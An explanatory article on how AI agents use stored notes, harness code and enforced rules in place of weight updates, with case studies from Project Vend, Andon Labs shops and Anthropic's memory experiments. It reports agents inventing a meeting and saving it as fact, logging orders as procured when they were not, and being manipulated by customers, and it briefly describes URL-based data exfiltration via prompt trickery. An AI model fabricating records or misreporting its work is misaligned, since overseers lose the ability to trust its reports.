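# External memory, scaffolding and rule layers as substitutes for learning in AI agents

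## Why agents forget, and what developers add

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, for instance by searching files or fetching web pages. Once trained and released, the model normally does not change until a new version replaces it, so an agent that has handled a thousand customer complaints runs on the same model as it did for the first. To compensate, developers add stored notes, control code and rules around the model, which do part of what learning does for a person.

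A model's weights hold what it retains from training. They are the numbers, often billions, that determine which text it produces for a given input, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Everything else the model takes into account has to be in its input, and the context window limits how much can be included at once. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output.

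### How an agent runs

An article by Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffolding, combines the user's request with standing instructions in a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, possibly after hundreds of tool calls. Each request is stateless, meaning that it does not rely on anything the server kept from the previous one, so Codex resends the conversation history every time. This resending makes the agent seem like one continuous worker. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces it with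 a shorter version, a step called compaction, which can lose instructions that still matter.

A correction works within one conversation. Suppose an office agent has to download a supplier's price list. On Monday it makes up a plausible web address and gets an error page, and the user replies that all supplier addresses are in a shared directory file. The harness includes that reply in the history it sends with every later request, so the agent looks addresses up for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from text in the context window and ends when the text is gone.

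On Tuesday the user opens a new session. In Claude Code, a coding agent comparable to Codex, every session begins with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's documentation. Monday's correction did not change the model's weights, so unless something outside the model has kept it, the agent guesses again. Praise doesn't change the weights either, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. Even products that seem to remember their users work this way. When ChatGPT recalls someone's name, it is looking up information in its context, and its weights stay the same, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

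### What can change when the weights cannot

A short formula makes the situation exact. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $k$ for the context and $a$ for the model's output, which may be an answer or a request for a tool. Then

$$a \sim p_\theta(a \mid k), \qquad k = h(s, M)$$

The first part means that the model samples its output from a probability distribution determined by the weights and the context. The second part means that the harness code $h$ builds the context from the current situation $s$ (the task and the session so far) and the contents of storage, $M$. If $\theta$ stays the same, two sessions with the same context have the same distribution over outputs, whatever happened between them. A lasting change then has to come through $M$, through $h$, or through software that intercepts $a$ before it takes effect. The user can also learn to phrase the task better, but this does not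 change the agent.

A paper by a group called the Memento-Team, *Memento-Skills* (2026), spells out the part that concerns memory. In the letters used above, its equation is

$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{m \in M_t} \mu(m \mid s, M_t)\; p_\theta(a \mid s, m)$$

The left side is the probability that the whole agent does $a$ in situation $s$, given what its memory holds at time $t$. For each stored item $m$, the right side multiplies the probability $\mu$ that the system retrieves the item, meaning that it picks the item for the context, by the probability that the fixed model does $a$ with that item in its context. It then adds up these products.

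Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memory holds Monday's note about the directory and an unrelated note about invoices, and that retrieval picks the right one 80% of the time. The model looks up the address in 95% of cases when it sees the directory note and in 30% when it sees the invoice note. The agent then looks up the address with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. Perfect retrieval would raise this to 0.95. Any further gain would require a better note, because how well the model uses a given note depends on its weights, which stay fixed.

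The memory also has to get its contents from somewhere. *Memento-Skills* describes a cycle of reading, acting and writing:

1. **Read.** The system takes in a new task and retrieves the stored item most likely to help. Its items are small folders of instructions and code, and it creates a new one if nothing fits.
2. **Act.** The fixed model works on the task with that item in its context.
3. **Write.** An automatic judge marks the result, and the system updates the item's success rate. After a failure it also stores a general tip, works out which item was most to blame and rewrites it. An item that keeps failing gets a thorough restructuring or a replacement. The system tests a rewritten item on a made-up case and restores the old version if the new one fails.

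The next time a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves the changed item and behaves differently, although its weights haven't changed. Much depends on the judge, which in this design has a reference answer to compare with. In the office example, the user is the judge. An agent with neither a reference answer nor an attentive user can store a wrong lesson as easily as a right one. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) warn that the error can then spread. A bad entry leads to a flawed procedure, and the records of that procedure add more bad entries to memory.

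### Three additions and one web address

The first addition is external memory: text, code or data that the harness stores outside the model and puts back into the context window in later sessions. For the price list, one line saying that supplier addresses are in the directory file is enough. In Claude Code, the user can write this line into an instruction file, a text file that the harness loads when a session starts, or the model can save it as a note. Anthropic lists a repeated mistake as one reason to add to an instruction file, and in this example the agent repeats its mistake on Tuesday. Zhou and colleagues describe the effect as a shift from recall to recognition, because the model can use a relevant line in its context instead of having to produce the address from its weights. This works as long as somebody saved the line, retrieval finds it, the model acts on it and it is still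 true. If a colleague moves the directory on Wednesday, the agent will follow the note and look in the wrong place.

Orchestration code, the second addition, is the part of the harness that determines which step, tool or model call comes next. A developer could have it look up the supplier's address before calling the model, or have the model supply only the supplier's name and let the code fill in the rest. Either way, the model no longer has to guess the address. The lookup is as reliable as ordinary software, but it covers only the cases the developer foresaw. If a supplier is missing from the directory, the agent is in the same position as it was on Monday, unless the developer wrote code for that case too.

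Rules can be text or software. A text rule works only if it is in the model's context and the model follows it. For example, a copy of Claude Code's built-in instructions, posted online as *Claude Code System Prompt*, forbids the model to generate or guess web addresses for the user unless it is confident that they are for help with programming. This exception leaves the decision to the model, which may well be confident about a wrong address.

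An enforced rule is a check that software outside the model makes before an action runs, whatever the model decides. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes one such rule. The tool that Claude models use to download pages accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in search results, so it rejects any address the model made up. The rule is meant for security, because an attacker could trick a model into building an address that contains private data, and fetching that address would leak the data. The same check would also stop the office agent's guess.

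The rule does not supply the right address or make the model less prone to guess. The refusal comes back as an error message, which may prompt a proper lookup in that session, but the next session can start with another guess and another refusal. The rule also covers only the route that has the check. In Codex, Bolin notes, the restrictions on files and network access apply to the built-in command tool, while third-party tools have to enforce their own limits. An agent with two ways of fetching a page needs the check on both.

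### Why developers do not simply retrain

The direct remedy would be to train the model on Monday's correction overnight. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience gained in use. The Oxford initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights, whereas *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts changes to stored notes and procedures. Developers seldom update the weights this way, for several reasons.

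The most obvious reason not to retrain an agent's model is that changing weights takes large amounts of data and computing power. *Memento-Skills* gives this as the reason most agents run on frozen models. A few corrections also make a poor training set. In a fictional dialogue that opens the paper, a student proposes training on about 200 support tickets that the agent got wrong, and an older colleague answers that the model would overfit, fitting those tickets too closely to do better on new ones. Adding a line to a file is also faster than retraining. It takes seconds, and the change takes effect in the next session.

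Training a model on a new task can also make it worse at older ones, because a network stores its skills in overlapping sets of weights. Performance on the older tasks may drop sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues treat it as the central obstacle in the classical form of continual learning, where the earlier training data are no longer fully available for retraining. The loss can extend to safety training. It is also harder to undo than a bad note in external memory, which can be deleted.

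Many developers cannot retrain the commercial models they use over the internet, because the provider keeps the weights. Some providers sell fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on the customer's own examples, but it is becoming less available. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to a company email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, even active customers will not be able to start new training after January 6, 2027. Teams that use open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid this problem but still have the others.

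Fixed weights also have advantages. Transformer argues that if a model updated on every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily push it towards racism. A model that keeps learning also drifts away from the version its developers tested before release. Stored notes can cause similar drift, since an agent with six months of notes may behave quite differently from the one that passed the tests. But people can read the notes and undo them one at a time, which nobody can do with a change spread over billions of weights.

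Notes, instructions and tool descriptions share one limited context window, and models use some parts of a long input better than others. Anthropic recommends keeping an instruction file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less reliably. Zhou and colleagues would therefore keep slow-changing general abilities, such as understanding language, in the weights, and store whatever changes quickly or needs inspection outside them. A supplier's web address, for example, belongs outside the weights.

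### Origins

Three research systems from 2023, which Zhou and colleagues include in their history of the field, introduced much of this. Reflexion wrote short reflections on its failed attempts and kept them for later tries. Voyager saved behaviours that had worked as pieces of code that it could recombine in new tasks. MemGPT adapted the way an operating system manages a computer's memory. It kept a small working set in the context window, stored the rest outside and swapped material between the two as the task required.

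Such components are now standard in commercial agents. Zhou and colleagues find that Codex and Claude Code, though built by different companies, have converged on much the same harness. Both limit how long the loop may run, require human approval at certain points, enforce permission settings in software, and summarize older history. Instruction files are just as widespread. When a user sets up Claude Code in an existing project, it can read the project's rule files for rival products such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot and add the relevant parts to its own.

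## Project Vend, a shop run by Claude

Coding agents usually start each session with a new task, but a shopkeeper has to keep track of last week's orders and promises, and loses money for as long as a price stays too low. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, let a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, covers this first phase.

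### The first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the shop and posed as its wholesaler.

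The shop's full history would have been too long for the context window, so Claudius also had external memory in the form of tools for keeping notes, for example on its balance and expected cash flow.

Claudius did some of the work well. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. But the shop lost money. After an employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest drop in the shop's net worth came from buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them at a loss. Claudius also turned down easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied that it would keep the request in mind.

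Customers also persuaded Claudius to offer discount codes. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced it would eliminate the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

In-context learning accounts for the announcement, since the employee's argument was in the context window at the time. Anthropic does not say what caused the relapse. Claudius may never have saved the decision, may have saved it and not looked it up, or may have had it in context and given in to the next customer anyway. Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial challenges, but it also suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to grant requests. Another episode points to that second cause. A customer told Claudius that it was selling Coke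 Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and Claudius changed nothing. Memory could not have helped there, because the correction was already in the context window.

The notes could also preserve falsehoods, and nothing in a notes file distinguishes an invented event from a real one. On March 31 Claudius made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with that team that never happened, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff and went back to normal, so the false note did little harm.

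### A newer model with the same weakness

By late August, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of several companies and had tried six models. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales at over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in. The agents gave discounts even when explicitly instructed not to, which again suggests that forgetting was only part of the problem.

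One agent, running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The agent could evidently calculate the loss, but it did so, and wrote to Andon Labs for guidance, only after someone asked whether the offer was financially viable. It estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue, and eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that reminders of the profit goal, from its own staff or from well-meaning customers, effectively countered customers' demands.

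### Records and required checks

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports on the second phase. Claudius ran first on Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had not trained either model to run a shop and had added no new defences against manipulation. The business had grown to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare.

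Several additions handled work that Claudius had previously done from its notes or not at all. It got customer relationship software to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. It could also set reminders for itself and create payment links to collect money before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, so it no longer had to write the cost down or remember to look it up.

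Anthropic also changed how Claudius handled requests for new products. In the first phase, Claudius tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then prompted it to check both with its research tools before answering. Quoted prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes, though it gives no figure for the effect. It compares such procedures to "a kind of institutional memory".

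A required check can replace a remembered lesson because the agent doesn't have to remember it. Suppose Claudius had saved the note "find out the cost before quoting" after its first loss on tungsten. To benefit from the note, the agent has to retrieve it at the next request, which may be for a different product, such as a silver ring. With invented numbers, if the agent retrieves the note for 60% of requests and follows it 90% of the time when it does, it checks the cost for 54% of requests (assuming it never checks without the note). A line in the standing instructions is in the context for every request, so the figure rises to 90%. The check also fetches the current price, whereas a note saying "tungsten cubes cost $40" goes out of date.

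Anthropic writes of "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it did so by prompting, so the procedures were written rules that the model could still skip. By contrast, Claudius had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to make each purchase. Andon Labs describes a case in which pranksters made a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a human still handled the final step.

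The learning was done by people at Anthropic and Andon Labs, who looked at a month of losses, worked out that hasty quotes were one cause and wrote the remedy into the prompt. Claudius did not discover the procedure and could not have extended it to a kind of mistake that its developers had not noticed. In one such case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Checking supplier prices was no help, because the problem was a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. The plan went ahead until another employee pointed out the law.

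### A chief executive on the same model

A supervising agent, Seymour Cash, had also approved the onion contract. Anthropic had added Cash as the shop's chief executive for the second phase. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel. Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed Cash's approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. One purpose was to stop the indiscriminate discounts and free items.

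After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that refunds and store credits give up revenue entirely, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Some of the generosity may have moved from discounts and free items to refunds and credits. Without the underlying counts, nobody can work out the net effect of Cash's supervision.

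Cash also denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of all requests. Some approvals may have been right, since a shop that loses an order should refund it. Still, Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money despite having Cash as its chief executive.

A second check is worth most when it catches the mistakes that the first one misses. Let $W$ be the event that the worker agrees to a bad deal and $S$ the event that the supervisor approves it. The chance that the deal goes through is

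$$P(W \cap S) = P(W)\,P(S \mid W)$$

Suppose the worker accepts 20% of bad deals and the supervisor, judging the same deals alone, would also accept 20%. Only 4% get through if their errors are independent, but if the same deals fool both, all 20% get through and the supervisor makes no difference. Two agents with the same weights are probably closer to the second case, because they have the same gaps in knowledge and the same trained tendency to please. Different instructions can make their judgments differ a little, and Cash did refuse some requests. But neither agent noticed a problem with the onion contract, and Anthropic attributes Cash's blind spots to the shared model.

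Two copies of a model can also make each other perform worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Cash and Claudius had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs had seen the same pattern in August in a deployment with a chief executive agent and two operations agents. When a customer suggested stocking gym memberships, the operations agent promised over $500 a month at zero risk, and the chief executive replied that this would transform the "empire". During a delay over refunds, the chief executive filled its notes with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse. Andon Labs found that, in extreme cases, this kind of escalation stopped agents from using their tools efficiently. Stricter prompting later stopped Cash's nightly conversations.

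Another new agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks the clear division of work helped, since Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Clothius did not have to spot another agent's mistakes, so a weakness it shared with Claudius mattered less.

### How far one shop can separate the causes

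Anthropic changed most of these things within a few months and kept adjusting the setup throughout, so the phases were not clearly separated. Anthropic also said that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. A drop in discounts after Cash's arrival could therefore be partly due to the new chief executive, better prompts, a newer model or employees' waning interest in haggling. The merchandise profits also had an outside cause, because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made engraved tungsten cubes cheaper to produce.

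Still, the evidence supports some explanations better than others. A newer model alone was probably not enough, since Sonnet 4 was the model behind the $1 Cybertruck. The case for the required checks is stronger because quotes changed in just the way that checking would change them, but it rests on the judgement of the people who ran the shop. The case for the chief executive is the weakest, even though it has the most figures. There is no separate evidence for or against Sonnet 4.5, which may have contributed a good deal.

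One shop is enough to show that an agent can agree to drop its discounts and then bring them back the same week. Finding out how often this happens, and which change prevents it, would take an experiment that gives the same model the same requests many times, with and without the check. Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, could be used for this, although Anthropic notes that simulations miss much of what real customers come up with. The company also lent the setups from both phases to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that machine went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. The better results at Anthropic's offices may have depended partly on customers who had stopped trying to break the system.

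### Larger businesses in 2026

Andon Labs came to see the original task as solved. When it announced a new project in April 2026, it called vending machines "too easy" for the latest models (quoted in Feedbagel, *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*). In June its co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no figures and has an interest in the result, but his claim fits the trend in Anthropic's December report.

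The record-keeping problems returned under a heavier load. Before a conference, about 25 Fortune journalists sent an Andon Labs agent dozens of requests for supplies at once. Lichtenberg reports that the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as procured when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said this happened because the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

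Andon Labs has also handed whole businesses to agents. One, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Another, Luna, got $100,000 and a three-year lease in San Francisco to open a shop, Andon Market, and make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the shop had not made a profit by August. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary drawing on reporting by Time magazine, gives the balance as $61,186 after five months.

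Luna had written a handbook for its employees. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones would lead to dismissal, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna formally recorded only six of these and let the rest pass. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

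Luna had an attendance rule but lost track of it. In Project Vend, people put the price check into the prompt, so Claudius saw it with every request. Luna's rule was in a stored document, and a late arrival did not by itself cause the agent to open it, so the rule depended on retrieval just as an ordinary note does. Ordinary software that counted late arrivals and showed Luna the relevant clause after the third would have avoided the problem. But forgetfulness may not be the whole explanation. Stan also reports months of warnings and extra training that led to no contractual step, and a model inclined to please might have been lenient even with the handbook in view.

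Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning and later dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

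## Claude's memory notes and their offline review

Luna wrote down its attendance rule and still lost track of it, so an agent needs more than a place to store text. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 6, 2026) describes how the company organises what Claude agents keep between sessions and reports experiments on which notes help. Anthropic uses "memory" only for knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps for later sessions, which excludes changes to the weights, in-context learning and compaction.

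### From raw record to preloaded text

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026), a Korean summary, distinguishes four layers of stored material by what they hold and how a later session uses them. The office agent that guessed a supplier's web address can serve as an example.

The bottom layer is the transcripts, the raw records of what the user asked, what the agent did and what came back. Monday's transcript contains everything from that session, including the made-up address, the error page and the user's correction.

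The agent writes notes while it works, such as "Supplier addresses are in the shared directory file (confirmed by the user)." On Tuesday, it can read a note from Monday instead of going through all of Monday's work.

Claude writes and maintains a wiki, a set of linked pages that sits above the notes. Each page gathers what the notes and transcripts contain on one subject. For example, a page on suppliers could link the note about addresses to another about invoices.

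The top layer is a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session, so the agent sees it without having to search for it or know that it exists. In Claude Code's automatic memory, this text is the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, which indexes the rest. A line there about late arrivals, with a link to the handbook, would have reminded the agent of Luna's rule.

Offline review works on all of these layers. Between sessions, a model rereads the transcripts, checks the notes against them, corrects mistakes, merges duplicates, links pages and chooses what to include in the preloaded text. Anthropic calls this dreaming, after the way the human brain replays recent experience during sleep. As 박 points out, the experiments do not show that agents remember the way brains do. Researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a closer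 parallel, sleep-time compute, in which a model reorganises its material between requests.

People can correct the notes too. According to Anthropic's guide *Using agent memory*, developers using Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers, can read and edit each stored item directly. Every change creates a permanent version, so they can see what the agent wrote and restore an earlier state.

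### Why a note is a bet

An agent has to write a note before it knows what later tasks will require, so Anthropic treats notes as predictions. An agent that writes down a rule predicts that the same pattern will come up again, and one that writes down a checked fact predicts that a later session will use it without checking it again.

A simple formula, which is not Anthropic's, shows what such a bet depends on. The expected value of a note is

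$$V = p\,\bigl[\,q\,g - (1-q)\,\ell\,\bigr] - c$$

where $p$ is the chance that a later session uses the note, $q$ is the chance that the note is true at that point, $g$ is the time it saves if true, $\ell$ is the time it wastes if false, and $c$ is the cost of writing it, storing it and searching past it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later session has a 50% chance of using a note, which saves 10 minutes if true, wastes 20 if false and takes 1 minute to keep. If the agent has tested the note and it is 90% likely to be true, its average value is 0.5 × (9 − 2) − 1 = 2.5 minutes. If the note is a guess with a 60% chance of being true, its average value is 0.5 × (6 − 8) − 1 = −2 minutes. Even a true note is useless if the agent can see the same information anyway, because $g$ is then zero and the note only loses time.

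### Database questions with and without notes

Anthropic measured the value of notes on a task from *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). Asawa and colleagues designed the benchmark's tasks so that an agent can improve only by learning from earlier items in the same series. In this task, the agent answers questions by querying a database whose layout it has to work out for itself. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a separate study that uses the task, lists some of the difficulties: prices may be in dollars or cents, dates come in different formats, and column names are abbreviated. The agent has a budget of 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction it leaves unused, so an agent that needs three queries scores 0.8.

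In Anthropic's experiment, Claude started each question in a fresh session. After answering, it received the correct answer and could write a note for later questions. Only the folder of notes carried over. Without it, the agent has to find out again each time whether prices are in cents. 박 gives these average scores:

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
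| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

The two newer models gained less in absolute terms because they started higher. All three closed somewhat more than half of the gap between their score without notes and the maximum of 1.

The contents of the notes varied considerably between models. An ideal note-taker that gets a question wrong would record the failure, form a hypothesis about the cause, test it and turn the result into a rule. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), describes how far each model got. Sonnet 4.6 stopped at the hypothesis and left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after the grader had marked them, and wrote a correction when it had been wrong. Opus 5 was the first to complete all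 four steps. Most of its entries contained a rule and how it knew the rule was right, answers to earlier questions, and warnings about traps.

Sonnet 4.6 also answered without reading its notes more than half the time, whereas Sonnet 5 read them first nine times out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and then test its hypotheses explicitly, its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641, according to *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026). The instruction changed both how often the model used its notes and how good the notes were, so the result does not show which mattered more.

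If the scores come from the same set of questions, Sonnet 4.6 with notes and a better prompt did about as well as Sonnet 5.5 without notes (0.641 against 0.644). Notes and instructions could therefore make up for using an older model on this task. But when Sonnet 5.5 also kept notes, it was far ahead again.

More detailed instructions did not help every model. Anthropic tested specific rules one at a time, and Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of having notes when told to record only failures. This is likely because the rule kept them from saving useful information from correct answers, such as which tables to combine. Under this rule, a model that seldom fails would have little to write down. Anthropic now gives its strongest models only general guidance to write a note when someone asks or when something is clearly worth keeping.

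The database task suits note-taking unusually well because the agent receives the right answer after every question and can use it to test its rules, which Claudius mostly could not do in its shop. The task is also only one part of the benchmark. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists the other areas as software engineering, signal processing, epidemiological forecasting, strategic games and demand forecasting. Anthropic was also testing its own models on a service it sells. It published some unflattering results, including the failures-only rule, but it chose the tasks, and an outside group might choose harder ones.

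### 413 files and one badge

Anthropic also let Claude models play Pokémon Red, a video game where players explore a large map, catch creatures and win badges by defeating gym leaders. Each model had a folder of notes that it could read and edit. Anthropic compared the folder of Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran Claudius in its first month, with that of the much newer Fable 5 after each had played for about 10,000 steps.

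Sonnet 3.7 treated everything as potentially useful and made a file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met. It ended up with 413 files in 225 folders, and it had earned one badge. Fable 5 had ten files and had earned four badges. Some reports count nine files because they leave out global.md, which is outside its two folders. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) puts the total length of the files at about 978,000 characters for Sonnet 3.7 and 43,400 for Fable 5.

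The game state changes constantly, so Sonnet 3.7's detailed records kept going out of date. As they piled up, it spent more of its effort reading and sorting them. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game.

Fable 5 wrote down only what the game would not show it. It left out the player's money and position, which are displayed on screen, but saved its plans, which would otherwise be lost. The top-level file held its current goals, plans for upcoming gym battles and its own rules for using the notes. It kept routes in one folder and tactics in the other. Opus 5.5 similarly kept a small set of notes that it revised as it played, and it finished the game.

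Even Fable 5 wrote some unsound notes. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then saved a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. One success is weak evidence for this rule, because catching depends partly on chance and the eighth attempt might have worked with the old timing too.

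The comparison also cannot show how much the notes contributed to the badges, because Fable 5 is a stronger model in other ways and would probably have beaten Sonnet 3.7 with no notes. To separate the effect of the notes from the model's other strengths, Anthropic could give each model the other's folder and see how far it gets. The 17 steps without a move are better evidence that keeping notes badly can hold an agent back, because Sonnet 3.7 spent them working on its files instead of playing.

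### The wrong side of Mt. Moon

Another run of the game shows the effect of a single false note. To get from Pewter City to Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who drops off a ledge near the entrance lands on the road back to Pewter City and cannot climb back up. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, as its landmark. The Center is on the western side, before the cave, but Claude wrote down that it was on the eastern side.

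When Claude next left the Center, it concluded from the note that it was past the mountain and recorded Mt. Moon as done. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. The fall was evidence against the note, but Claude's navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude decided it had walked too far west and kept believing the note. It ended up on the earlier road three times. After the third, it wrote that it would stop rather than keep going in circles. An automatic reply told it to continue, and it retreated to Pewter City to heal and restock. It had not reached Cerulean City when the run ended.

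Anthropic then ran an offline review on the folder with the wrong note. Claude compared the notes with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. Using the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and then reached Cerulean City.

The review could look at the whole route at once, while the player had explained one fall at a time. But the transcript also contained Claude's statement that the mountain was behind it. Accepting such statements would confirm the error, so a review has to give more weight to what the game displayed than to what the agent concluded. Checking the agent's claims against the record would probably also have exposed Claudius's note about a meeting with Anthropic's security team, since the meeting never took place and could not appear in any transcript.

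This was a single note that Anthropic knew was wrong before running the review. Measuring how often a review misses an error, or replaces a true note with a false one, would require checking many true and false notes. A review also cannot correct a note if nothing in the transcripts contradicts it, for example when a fact has changed since the last session.

### A wiki against plain search

Offline review can also build something new from the stored material. Anthropic tried this on the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had acquired in May. The collection had about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, far too much to fit in a context window. Over a series of sessions, each continuing where the previous one had stopped, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked wiki pages, merged duplicates and compared claims with the original files.

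Anthropic then asked Claude 25 questions about the company and graded the answers against lists of criteria. Using only the wiki, Claude met 13% of the criteria after two building sessions and 48% after 128. Using only file search, it met 53%. With both, it met 54% at first and 61% once the wiki had grown, which was 8 percentage points more than with search alone. That is a modest gain on 25 questions, though the combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

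The wiki helped more on 24 questions about mergers from a set of legal tasks called Harvey LAB. More than half of these questions required facts from several documents, and many also required judgement or arithmetic. Claude met 87% of the criteria when it consulted the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another LAB task, where Claude could often find the relevant fact by searching a single document, the wiki gave no clear benefit.

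Search finds a passage that resembles the question, which is enough if that passage contains the answer. If the answer depends on how a clause in one contract affects a payment in another, no single passage contains it, and the agent has to find both passages and connect them. A wiki page can store that connection for later sessions to reuse.

### Several agents, one table

Building a wiki can also lose information. In a simulated company acquisition, also from LAB, Claude had to write a briefing that correctly described the terms of a set of contracts. Several agents built the wiki at the same time and entered the terms in one shared table. They overwrote each other's entries, summarised some terms badly and left others out. The briefing based on this wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts, or 72%.

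Agents can overwrite each other's entries even if each one does its own work correctly. Suppose agents A and B both open the table when it is empty. A adds the terms of the first contract and saves its copy. B, whose copy is still empty, adds the terms of the second contract and saves. B's version replaces A's, so the table loses the first contract's terms, and neither agent gets an error message.

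Anthropic had Claude reflect on the failures, propose changes to the instructions for building the wiki, and rebuild it, instead of fixing the table by hand. The original instructions had left out that contract terms were the most important part. Under the new ones, each contract got its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. According to Lorica, the rebuilt wiki captured all 57 facts.

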